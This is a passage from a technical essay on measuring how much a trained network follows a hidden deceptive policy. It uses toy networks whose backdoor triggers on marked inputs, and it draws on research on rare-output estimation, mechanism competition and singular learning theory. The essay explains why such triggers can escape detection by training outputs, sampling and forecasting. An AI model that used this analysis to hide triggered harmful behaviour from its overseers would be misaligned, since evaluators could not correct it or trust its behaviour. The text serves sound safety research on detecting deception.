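An ideal Bayesian learner would do equally well in both columns. With relabelled rotations, the network's predictions gave rotations almost no weight, however many pairs supported them, and a network with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits. A network trained only to translate symbols using the header succeeded every time, but another network that also had to add the shift was right only 18.6% of the time.

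Networks also failed to detect functions of the form y = ax + b, even when the symbols had fixed meanings. The program for such a function is barely longer than one for a rotation. A hypothesis's weight in a network's outputs therefore depends on whether training can build the necessary computation, and program length is a poor measure of that.

The researchers also tested five commercial language models released in 2024 and 2025 on pair swaps. The models' weights usually moved in the right direction, but their average errors ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4o to 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o's error in uncertainty was about 55 times that of the small specialised transformer. The comparison is rough, because the researchers could see only the five most probable tokens from some models and drew only 20 samples per position from others. They also told the models only that the function was one-to-one,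 so a model could have followed Bayes's rule from a reasonable prior on pair swaps far below 0.5.

A weight fitted to next-token probabilities may be a poor guide to what a model does after it has reasoned in words. At positions with strong evidence for a pair swap, GPT-4o assigned 98.7% probability to the correct output as the next token. Overall, its direct predictions were right 21.4% of the time, but its answers were right only 9% of the time when it was asked to reason step by step.

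Like the posteriors decoded from activations, these weights are about the current input and start over with each new sequence.

### Several tasks in one prompt

Language models can also divide their output probability between tasks. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) called this task superposition in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. They gave Llama-3 70B a prompt with 20 examples each of sums answered in digits, English, French and Spanish, followed by "91 + 83". The model gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22.

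Xiong and colleagues describe the output as a weighted sum over tasks, with each weight equal to the probability of that task given the prompt. They call this description an over-simplification. When the prompt had equal numbers of examples of each task, the weights were unequal, and the tasks with the most weight differed from model to model. In the Qwen-1.5 family, the weights of larger models matched the proportions of examples in the prompt more closely.

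Even an exact match with those proportions would not make the weights a posterior over which task produced the prompt. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on prompts that each contained a single task, such as copying the second of eight characters. When a new prompt mixed examples of two tasks equally, the model gave the two answers about equal probability. But the mixed prompt is impossible under any hypothesis in which one task produced every example, so the posterior is undefined for a learner that considers only those hypotheses. The model behaved as if the task had been chosen separately for each example, which never happened in its training.

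To find out how the blend arises, Xiong and colleagues extracted a "task vector" for each task from the activations of Llama-3 8B. Prompts with mixed examples produced vectors that lay between those of the single tasks, in positions that reflected the mixture. They then inserted weighted averages of two task vectors into the model. The model again divided its probability between the two answers, but it gave more probability to irrelevant answers than it did with mixed prompts, and the division followed the chosen weights less closely. The weight in the activations therefore differs from the weight in the outputs, and the fourth condition, that changing the quantity has the effect the mixture formula predicts, holds only roughly.

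After the model produces the first token of an answer, it usually continues with a single task. Xiong and colleagues see this as an obstacle to using several answers at once, but a mixture that conditions on its own output would do the same. For example, if the answer begins with a digit, the posterior weight of the tasks that answer in words falls to almost zero.

### Whether the weight is in the network

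The experiment with hidden one-to-one mappings showed that a network can match a mixture's predictions without storing the mixture's weights. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open how a network would combine its strategies when it answers. The study of Markov chains offers some evidence that the components exist inside the network. Its researchers could reconstruct the training chains' probabilities from neurons in the feedforward blocks when the fitted weights favoured retrieving those chains, but not when the weights favoured estimating from pairs in the sequence.

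Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the same four strategies in two-layer transformers. They replaced the vector passing between two parts of the network with its average value and measured how much the output changed. Each strategy had its own subcircuit. The best generalising strategy finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads which states followed them. The best memorising strategy averages information about neighbouring pairs into a task vector, which a later feedforward block uses to retrieve the predictions of a stored chain. When they moved this vector from one sequence to another, the network's predictions for the second sequence followed the first sequence's chain.

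These subcircuits are good candidates for components that one can specify without their weights, as the fifth condition requires. But the task vector appears to encode a posterior over the stored chains, so swapping it changes a belief about the input rather than the balance between memorising and generalising, which is the weight in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula.

For that balance, Gibson and colleagues suggest the picture

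p ≈ θp_a + (1 − θ)p_b

where p_a and p_b are the predictions of two subcircuits and θ is a gate between them. They use it to explain how training chooses between subcircuits and do not identify θ with a particular part of the standard transformer. They also built a simplified transformer whose output really is an average over four paths, with learned weights that sum to 1. Because a standard transformer adds logits instead, it can match such an average only if other parts of the network produce it.

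Even if θ existed, it would not behave like a posterior weight during training. The gate would move towards the subcircuit that predicts better, and that subcircuit would then receive larger parameter updates while the other received smaller ones. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other subcircuit would eventually have predicted better. Bayes's rule, by contrast, changes only the weights of hypotheses, not the hypotheses themselves.

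Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by slowing only the learning of the generalising subcircuit. This roughly doubled the number of training chains needed before the network generalised. The intervention changed neither the training loss nor the program length of the ideal predictors, so a formula based on those two quantities would have to account for the change through its fitted constants.

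Near the threshold, at about 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random starting points either developed the generalising subcircuit or memorised, with few intermediate cases. If half of them did each, the average of their outputs would have a fitted weight of about 0.5. That weight would be the probability of a training outcome and would not describe any single network.

The fit can't identify the mechanism either. With enough training chains and a large enough task vector, the circuit that normally memorises can also learn to generalise. A fitted weight of 1 on the generalising predictor could therefore come from either of two different circuits.

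### Why the fit cannot find D

The method fails for H and D on the training data. H and D have identical output probabilities on every unmarked input, so the numerator and denominator of the least-squares formula are both zero. The table shows the difference between a blend's probability of harm and the network's for various weights on D.

| Weight on D | Unmarked input, A or B | Marked input, Network A | Marked input, Network B |
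|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.485 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |

On unmarked inputs, every weight fits either network's outputs perfectly. A marked input reveals the weight, but only if the researcher has described D correctly. Suppose the researcher expects D to act on requests in a certain language, but it really acts on requests after a certain date. The fit would then give the D they described a weight of 0 in both networks, with no fitting error to reveal the mistake.

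Small differences between H and D on ordinary inputs would hardly help in estimating the weight. If their probabilities differ by 0.0001 and the network's output is 0.001 away from the closest blend, the estimated weight can be wrong by 10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over more inputs reduces the error only if the network's deviations are unrelated to the difference between H and D.

A researcher also cannot forecast behaviour on marked inputs the way *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* forecast performance on new chains, because in that paper the training data had determined the weights.

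### Predicting the weight from complexity

Researchers might get around this problem by calculating D's weight instead of measuring it. They could estimate β from strategies that do differ on the training data, then apply the complexity term to H and D. The ratio of H's weight to D's would be 2 raised to the power K_D^β − K_H^β.

The answer depends heavily on β. Suppose H's program takes 10,000 bits and D's takes 100 bits more. With β = 1, D's weight is about 2^−100. With β = 0.5, it is 0.41, and D's program would have to be about 1,370 bits longer than H's for D's weight to fall to 0.01. Wurgaft and colleagues found that β decreased as they widened the feedforward blocks of their small transformers. If that continued in much larger networks, the complexity term would give less and less protection against D.

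In three classification settings with few training tasks, the memorising and generalising predictors had nearly equal loss and programs of about the same compressed length. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula therefore favoured neither strongly, yet the networks were very close to memorising. To get a good fit, they had to multiply the length of the generalising program by 5, and even then the formula gave memorising too little weight in some cases. They could see that a correction was needed because the two predictors' outputs still differed enough to tell which one the network followed. With H and D, it would not be possible to tell this from outputs on the training data.

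## The share of inputs a mechanism controls

In Network B, D either fully determines the output for an input or has no effect on it, so a small number assigned to D can only describe how often D has control. The next candidate for D's weight is therefore the fraction of inputs for which D determines the output.

### Testing for control

To find out whether a mechanism decides an output, researchers can remove it, or replace its activity with activity recorded on other inputs, and see whether the output changes. For D, this gives

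share = fraction of inputs on which removing D changes the probability of harm by more than τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. On a marked input, removing D from Network B and letting H take over lowers the probability of harm from 0.99 to one in a million. Doing the same in Network A lowers it from 0.0099 to one in a million. If τ is 0.5, D controls no inputs in A and 1 in 10,000 in B. If τ is 0.001, D controls 1 in 10,000 in both.

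The share also depends on which inputs the researcher counts. In B it is 0 over the training data, 0.0001 over the inputs after release, and 1 over an attacker's collection of marked inputs. The posterior weight of a complete hypothesis would be the same in all three cases.

The shares of different mechanisms also don't have to add up to 100%. If every output needs two mechanisms, removing either one changes every output, so each controls 100% of the inputs. If either mechanism would be enough alone, removing just one changes nothing, so each controls 0%. Removing a mechanism can also change nothing because later parts of the network compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair.

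### Recall against copying

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) counted how often each of two mechanisms prevails inside a language model. Each of their 10,000 prompts stated a falsehood and then began the same sentence again, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model continues with "Apple" if it recalls the fact and with "Google" if it copies from the prompt. In GPT-2 small, copying prevailed on 96% of the prompts.

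Two attention heads in the last two layers provided most of the opposition to copying. Both attend to the false answer in the prompt and lower its logit, rather than raising the logit of the true answer. Removing both heads reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, so by the removal test they determine the answer on at least 3.48% of the prompts. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five instead raised the share to 50%, while changing only two of the model's 33,264 attention values. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a similar change to three values raised the share from 30% to 50%.

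Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and found that GPT-2 small gave the true answer on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts when the misleading sentence was left out. The original design required this for all of them. After they corrected the data, the main results held, but the shares varied widely with the wording.

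| Form of the prompt | Factual answers | Factual answers after strengthening the two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with "Review" | 1.9% | 31% |
| Starts with "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46% |
| Starts with "Assess" | 6.4% | 49% |
| Starts with "Redefine" and ends with a question | 49.8% | 94% |

These percentages exclude answers that were neither the true nor the false one. After the intervention, such answers made up almost a third of the replies to the question prompts, as one would expect if the heads suppress copying without recalling anything.

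Rephrasing the second sentence as a question raised the factual share tenfold without any change to the network. Strengthening the two heads made factual answers the majority only for prompts about cars, computers and the internet. Many of the car and computer prompts contained the true answer in a product name, such as "Honda Aviator". In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found no comparably specialised heads, and their interventions raised the factual share only from 15% to 22%.

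A statement such as "recall controls 4% of inputs" therefore describes GPT-2 small on one set of prompts. The corresponding set for D is whatever people will send after release, which a developer can only guess.

Counting wins also treats a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one. In Network A, the harmless action is always more probable, so counting the most likely outputs would give D a share of 0%, even though A acts harmfully on about one marked input in a hundred when its outputs are sampled.

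### Average weight and harm

One could average D's weight over all inputs instead of counting wins. In B, this average equals the share because the weight is always 0 or 1. In A, it is the constant weight.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| D's weight on an unmarked input | 0.01 | 0 |
| D's weight on a marked input | 0.01 | 1 |
| D's average weight in training | 0.01 | 0 |
| D's average weight after release | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
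| Share of inputs that D controls after release (τ = 0.5) | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Harmful acts per million inputs after release | about 1 | about 99 |

D's average weight after release is 100 times lower in B than in A, yet B does about 100 times as much harm. Someone who chose between the networks by comparing average weights would pick B, the more dangerous one. The comparison is even more misleading in training, where B's average is exactly zero and no one could detect the mistake from the outputs.

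The reason is that the average weight leaves out where D has its weight. If w(x) is D's weight on input x and h(x) is the probability that D would act harmfully on it, then

average of w(x)h(x) = (average of w) × (average of h) + covariance of w and h

The covariance measures how much weight and harmfulness vary together. The average of h is 0.000099 in both networks. In A, the weight never varies, so the covariance is zero and the harm rate is 0.01 × 0.000099, or about one in a million. Almost all of A's weight on D falls on inputs where D is harmless. In B, the product of the two averages is only about one in 100 million, and the covariance accounts for 99.99% of the harm rate.

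A low average weight still limits the average harm. Over any set of inputs, the harm rate can't exceed H's own rate plus D's average weight on that set. With an average weight of 0.0001, B has a harm rate of 0.000099, close to the limit, while A stays far below its limit of 0.01. But the limit holds only for the set of inputs used to compute the average. If an attacker sends only marked inputs, the harm rate rises to 0.99 in B and 0.0099 in A.

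We also can't use the average as D's weight on a single input. For a marked input, that would give an estimate of 0.0001 for B's chance of harm instead of 0.99.

### Estimating a share too small to sample

The direct way to measure D's share is to draw inputs at random and count the harmful outputs. If D controls one input in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If D controls one in a billion, it takes about three billion.

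The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes estimating such probabilities without finding any harmful inputs. Suppose a detector classifies an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once, and each of these depends on a different feature that is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling.

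This estimate can be wrong because it assumes the features are independent. If a single switch turned on all 20 features together, the true probability would be 1 in 100. The Center gives another example, in which a network computes a hard-to-predict bit from its input, computes the same bit again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two match. The output is always 1, but a method that models one layer at a time treats the bits as independent coin flips and estimates the probability of a 1 as 0.5.

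In research for the Center, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods for estimating how often a transformer gives a particular token the highest logit (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*). The transformers had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as Python code or Spanish words. Wu and Hilton chose tokens that had the highest logit with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls.

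Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. For Network B, a tester might draw 1,000 inputs of which half are marked, instead of 1 in 10,000. About 495 would lead to harm. Each harmful case counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a case, so the estimate is 495 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.000099, which matches the true rate. But the tester needs a way to produce marked inputs. If the tester finds none, the estimate is zero whatever the true rate.

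Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from activations. They split each input's last activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part, which turns n real vectors into n² artificial ones. Their estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token. This method was less accurate than importance sampling, but it can work without any example of an input that produces the token. Wu and Hilton compare the problem to a cryptographic hash function, where finding an input with a given output is infeasible but estimating how often that output occurs is easy. A trigger that works like a password would make D similarly hard to find by search.

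Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined these methods on the same models and found that importance sampling often estimated the probabilities of the rarest outputs as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. The method that recombines activations avoided zeros but overestimated outputs' probabilities, most of all for the rarest ones.

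Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. It draws a population of artificial activation vectors from a distribution fitted to real ones.
2. It scores each vector by how close the target token is to having the highest logit.
3. It keeps the best-scoring vectors, records what fraction they are, and replaces the rest with varied copies of them.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the target token comes first, then multiplies the fractions together.

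Nine rounds that each keep a tenth of the vectors would give an estimate of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate as the older activation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. The older method might therefore be the better choice for a deceptive policy, where a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

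These activation methods still extrapolate from sampled inputs. If B's switch leaves no trace in the activations on unmarked inputs, a distribution fitted to those activations contains no information about D. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a newer method that needs no samples, because it calculates statistics of the activations layer by layer from the network's parameters. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method can outperform sampling even on rare events, but its guarantees and experiments cover only simple networks with random parameters and normally distributed inputs. The Alignment Research Center warns that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its risk.

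### Which inputs to estimate over

Even a perfect method would estimate D's share of the training inputs as zero. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for deception on a distribution that gives every possible later input some probability, however small. The estimate would then show whether D ever takes control, but not how often it will after release.

The Alignment Research Center expects a realistic deceptive system to be easier to detect than B. Such a system has to judge whether it is in training and will probably sometimes be wrong, so its rate of catastrophic actions should be higher than an honest system's even on training-like inputs. An estimate of this rate would only have to be accurate enough to tell the two systems apart. A system could also behave more like Network A and act harmfully at a constant low rate. Most systems process far more inputs after release than in training, so at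 a rate of one in 100 million, a million training inputs would produce harm with a probability of 1%, while a billion later inputs would almost certainly produce some.

Widening the distribution doesn't solve every case. The Center describes a system triggered by an input its testers can't construct, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the system predicts somebody will solve. For such cases, the Center proposes an estimate that uses all the system's information about future inputs, but nobody yet has a method for producing one.

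### Forecasting from a smaller test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. They used the highest values in a small test to predict the highest values among many more queries.

Two of their measures distinguish the toy networks. The behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the frequency of harmful replies is 0 in Network A and 0.0001 in B, the same as D's share. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply when each query gets one reply. Over 10,000 typical inputs after release, this risk is about 1% for A and 63% for B.

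The forecast assumes that, among the riskiest queries, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the highest elicitation probability one would expect. Suppose p is one in a million for 100 queries and one in 10,000 for 1,000 queries. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, p will be about 0.002 for 10,000 queries and 0.017 for 100,000. Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten highest values in each test.

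They applied it to requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Forecasts of behaviour frequency were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of focusing on the riskiest, was typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000.

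This is a large improvement, but it depends on risk rising gradually from ordinary queries to the worst ones, and B's risk doesn't rise that way. If every unmarked input had an elicitation probability of one in a million, the ten highest values in a test with no marked inputs would all be one in a million, and you couldn't predict the jump to 0.99 from them. A test of 1,000 queries would have about a 10% chance of including a marked input if the queries were drawn from the inputs after release, and no chance if they came from the training distribution. Jones and colleagues studied larger numbers of queries but not different kinds.

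Low elicitation probabilities also take many samples to measure. Angell and colleagues, who found rare harmful replies by repeated sampling, reduced the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. They drew replies from a version of the model steered to be less safe, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. This addresses the kind of rarity found in A on a marked input, where the same query usually gets a harmless reply.

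Their results also suggest that real inputs don't divide as neatly as the toy ones. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful reply was 1.3 in 10 million for the original wording and 28 in 100 for the most harmful rewording. A share measured on one set of wordings could be far too low for another set with the same meaning.

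### Alice and Bob

All of these estimates assume a deceptive mechanism whose share could be measured. Marks and colleagues, who proposed the persona selection model, give an example in which no persona is deceptive. A language model has learned to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Its developers then train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics.

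The model could learn to simulate a version of Alice who knows the results of the 2024 Olympics and lies about them. Or it could simulate the honest Alice on most questions and switch to Bob when someone asks about those Olympics. In that case neither character lies, because Bob really doesn't know the results and Alice never answers questions about them, but the system as a whole still conceals information it contains.

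The example suggests that a system can be deceptive without having a deceptive component. If researchers listed the personas and gave each a weight, the total weight on deceptive personas would be zero. A probe that detected when a persona was lying should also find nothing. Researchers could measure Bob's share of inputs, but Bob is an honest character with outdated knowledge.

Arguably, the switch is itself the deceptive component, because it determines when the system hides what it knows. If researchers disabled it so that Alice answered every question, the concealment would end. By the removal test, the switch therefore controls every question about the 2024 Olympics. Marks and colleagues describe a similar possibility in which a mechanism for choosing personas pursues an aim that no persona has, such as keeping users engaged. They expect such a mechanism to be simple compared with the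 personas, and its aim to be predictable from the training that produced it.

But the removal test doesn't single out the switch. If researchers removed Bob, and Alice answered his questions instead, the concealment would also end, so Bob controls the same inputs as the switch. Other tests could at least distinguish switching from lying. Giving Bob knowledge of the Olympics should make him answer truthfully, whereas the lying Alice already has that knowledge. Researchers could also ask about the Olympics and then about an unrelated event from 2023 in the same conversation. Bob would know about neither, while the lying Alice would deny knowing only about the first. But a switch that acted separately on each question could bring the honest Alice back for the second.

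The reply also changes what the weight could belong to. A hypothesis in a mixture must assign probabilities to answers, and a switch only chooses between personas. The switch counts as a hypothesis only when combined with Alice and Bob, and together they are the whole system.

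## Posterior mass over whole networks

For neural networks, "posterior" has its textbook meaning when the distribution is over the network's parameters. Each setting of the parameters is a complete rule for predicting outputs, so Bayes's rule applies to it directly. After n training examples, the posterior density at the setting w is

p(w | data) = φ(w) × e^(−nLₙ(w)) / Z

Here φ is the prior, Lₙ(w) is the average log loss on the n training examples, and Z rescales the total to 1. The factor e^(−nLₙ(w)) is the likelihood. A natural prior is the distribution from which the training program draws the network's starting parameters.

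A single parameter setting has a density but no mass, just as a point on a line has no length. The posterior mass of a region of parameter space is the integral of the density over that region. D's mass is therefore the integral over all the settings that behave as D does on both marked and unmarked inputs.

### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Nobody can compute such integrals exactly for a large network. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, approximates them when n is large. The free energy F of a region is the negative logarithm of its mass before division by Z, and to a first approximation

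F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is its learning coefficient. A region whose free energy is lower by 4.6 has about 100 times as much mass. (The formula for memorising and generalising strategies also had a loss term and a complexity term, but it measured complexity by program length.)

The learning coefficient λ describes how much of the nearby parameter space performs almost as well as the best point. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) defines it using V(ε), the prior probability of the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ. Halving ε then divides V(ε) by 2^λ, which is about 1,000 for λ = 10 and 4,000 for λ = 12.

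In simple cases, λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises quadratically. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet gives the example of a network with ten parameters whose loss is a sum of eight squares. The loss stays constant in the two remaining directions, which are called free, and λ is 4. Neural networks have many free directions because one can often change their parameters without changing their outputs. This property makes them "singular".

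The term λ ln n comes from the volume of low-loss parameter settings, which shrinks as n grows. If a network's average loss exceeds the minimum by 1/n, its likelihood after n examples is lower by a factor of e. Most of a region's mass therefore comes from settings within about 1/n of its lowest loss. Their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that is λ ln n.

### Two regions with equal loss

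Suppose two regions have the same lowest loss, with learning coefficients of 10 and 12. After a million examples, their free energies differ by 2 × ln 1,000,000, or 27.6, so the second region has about a trillionth of the first one's mass. The table compares this with two fixed hypotheses that predict equally well, assuming equal starting weights and ignoring the formula's smaller terms.

| Training examples | Second weight ÷ first, fixed hypotheses | Second mass ÷ first, regions |
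|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10^−4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10^−8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10^−12 |

Bayes's rule produces both columns. Each region contains settings that predict slightly worse than its best one, and more data makes their likelihoods negligible. The region with the higher learning coefficient loses more of its volume this way. So D's share of the posterior can change during training even if D never makes a worse prediction than H.

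The direction of the change depends on which policy has the lower learning coefficient. Parameters that affect only marked inputs don't change the training loss, so D's harmful behaviour adds nothing to λ. The switch may increase λ, because its parameters have to keep that behaviour off on every training input. If D therefore needs four more constrained directions than H, its λ is 2 higher, as in the example.

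But a longer program doesn't always have a higher learning coefficient. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) studies programs that occasionally make errors in reading their own code. It shows that two programs with identical outputs can have different learning coefficients, and that built-in error correction puts an upper limit on the coefficient. A deceptive network with high redundancy could therefore have more mass than a shorter honest one. In the interview, Murfet says it is simply wrong to use description length as a measure of which networks have more posterior mass.

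The formula also suggests that a mass of 1% would be a coincidence. With a million examples and equal constant terms, D has about 1% of H's mass only if its learning coefficient exceeds H's by 1/3. At a trillion examples, the same difference leaves D with 0.01%. If D's coefficient were instead lower than H's by 2, D would have nearly all the mass. The constant terms, which include the prior's share for each region, can matter at realistic sample sizes, as Murfet says they did in his experiments. But they would have to offset the difference in λ ln n almost exactly to leave D near 1%.

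### Transitions in the posterior and in training

When one region has lower loss and another has a lower learning coefficient, the balance of posterior mass between them shifts as data arrive. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this in a tiny network that compresses six numbers into two and reconstructs them. The network assigns each number an arrow in a plane. In one solution, the tips of five arrows form a regular pentagon and the sixth arrow has length zero, while in another, all six tips form a hexagon.

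| Solution | Loss | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 |

The pentagon should have more mass when there are few examples and the hexagon when there are many. The free energy formula predicted a crossover at about 600 examples, and when Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, they found it between 600 and 700.

They then ran gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The networks paused near solutions from the same family of polygons, but none moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues conclude that transitions in the posterior and transitions in training need not be related. Gradient descent has to move through parameter space, so it can fail to reach a region that is far away or behind a barrier of high loss. They conjecture only that each transition seen in training has a matching transition in the posterior.

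Similarly, a deceptive region could hold most of the posterior mass even if training cannot reach it, or hold very little and still be where training gets stuck.

### The volume around a trained network

If training did follow posterior mass, a developer would want to measure it. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate a related quantity called local volume, the probability that randomly drawn starting parameters would fall in a region around the trained network where outputs are nearly the same as its own. They usually allow an average divergence of up to 0.01 nats, a small difference in log loss.

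The method starts at the trained parameters, moves in a random direction, and finds the distance r at which the outputs differ too much from the trained network's. In the simplest version, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N over many directions, where N is the number of parameters. With 31 million parameters, a direction that reaches 1% further contributes about 10^134,000 times as much. The few directions that reach furthest therefore determine the average, and random sampling almost always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often, but they don't know how close it comes to the true volume.

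The estimated probability for Pythia 31M, a small language model, is one in 10^360,000,000. If a deceptive network had 1% of an honest one's volume, their exponents would differ by only 2 out of 360 million. No estimate of this kind is nearly precise enough to show that difference. A neighbourhood also contains only part of D's total mass, because distant parameter settings can compute the same function.

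Larger differences can show up in local volume. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters to do well on its training data and badly on a separate "poison" set. Its local volume was smaller than that of a normally trained classifier, even when measured on training images where the two behaved alike. They hope that such estimators will eventually help detect backdoors and scheming. The result is encouraging because the poisoned network's behaviour on its training data didn't reveal the problem. But the network also generalised badly on ordinary test images, whereas D differs from H on only one input in 10,000. The poisoned network also had the larger volume for much of training.

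### Whether gradient descent samples the posterior

The volume hypothesis, as stated in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), is that gradient descent finds a given kind of low-loss network about as often as a random choice of parameters would. The usual theoretical argument starts from the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, so the parameters fluctuate as the loss falls. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out conditions under which this noise makes training sample from a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to some power. The steps must be small, each batch must be a small part of the data, and the noise must vary slowly across parameter space. The temperature rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size.

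In the earlier example, tempering with a power of 0.001 makes a million examples count as a thousand, so the second region has a millionth of the first one's mass instead of a trillionth.

Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably doesn't sample exactly from the posterior. Even an algorithm designed to sample the posterior would need an unrealistically long time. The noise in ordinary training is also stronger in steep directions than in flat ones, which distorts the distribution within each region. They find it more plausible that training ends in each region with probability proportional to the region's volume. This weaker claim would be enough for the argument about D, which only requires the right frequencies for D and H.

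In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) compared these frequencies with an approximate posterior. They trained many identical small networks to separate two crescents of points, then grouped the solutions into clusters. Gradient descent put a larger share of the networks in one cluster than the approximate posterior did. The shares agreed closely once the researchers corrected for how easily training can reach each area, but they chose the scale of that correction by comparing how well different values fitted. Ordinary training follows the uncorrected frequencies. Their theory also assumes that training settles into a steady state, and it doesn't fully cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

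In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko studied networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1, and estimated how many of those with no training errors reach each level of accuracy on new images. The counts peak so sharply that a network drawn at random from this group would almost certainly have an accuracy near the peak. For the simplest of their three architectures, the table gives the peak accuracy and the average accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent.

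| Training images | Handwritten digits, random draw | Handwritten digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random draw | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap in accuracy generally narrows as data are added. Pakman and colleagues use this to reconcile earlier studies that had reached opposite conclusions with small and large datasets. Yet gradient descent still finds networks far from the peak, and these are extremely rare among the networks that fit the data. The peaks become sharper with more data, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that the networks found by training have become less rare.

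The answer also depends on architecture. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove in a simple setting that random drawing generalises worse as networks become wider and better as they become deeper. To their knowledge, the width result is the first proof that random drawing can be worse than gradient descent.

The experiment closest to H and D comes from Wang and Murfet, who used a task designed by Li and colleagues. A transformer learns to recognise correctly nested brackets, but its training data omit every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order. A rule that checks the nesting and a rule that only compares the two counts therefore both fit the data perfectly. The omitted sequences correspond to marked inputs. Of 100 trained networks, most learned to count and some learned to check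 the nesting. The average accuracy on the omitted sequences was 31%.

Wang and Murfet then changed the mix of training examples, using only sequences that both rules classify correctly. One change raised the learning coefficient of the nesting rule, and all 100 new networks learned to count. They designed another change to raise the learning coefficient of the counting rule, but it lowered both coefficients, and the nesting rule's fell more. This change raised the average accuracy on omitted sequences to 50%.

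Such examples would leave the odds between two fixed hypotheses unchanged, but here they changed the outcome in the direction the posterior predicts. This is good evidence that training responds to something like the learning coefficient, though it doesn't establish that the frequencies equal the posterior masses. Wang and Murfet call the match between gradient descent and the posterior a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

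### One training run in a hundred

If training samples from the posterior, and deceptive networks have 1% of the mass, about one training run in 100 produces a network that follows the deceptive hypothesis D on every input. Each finished network is a single point in parameter space, so no individual network is 1% deceptive.

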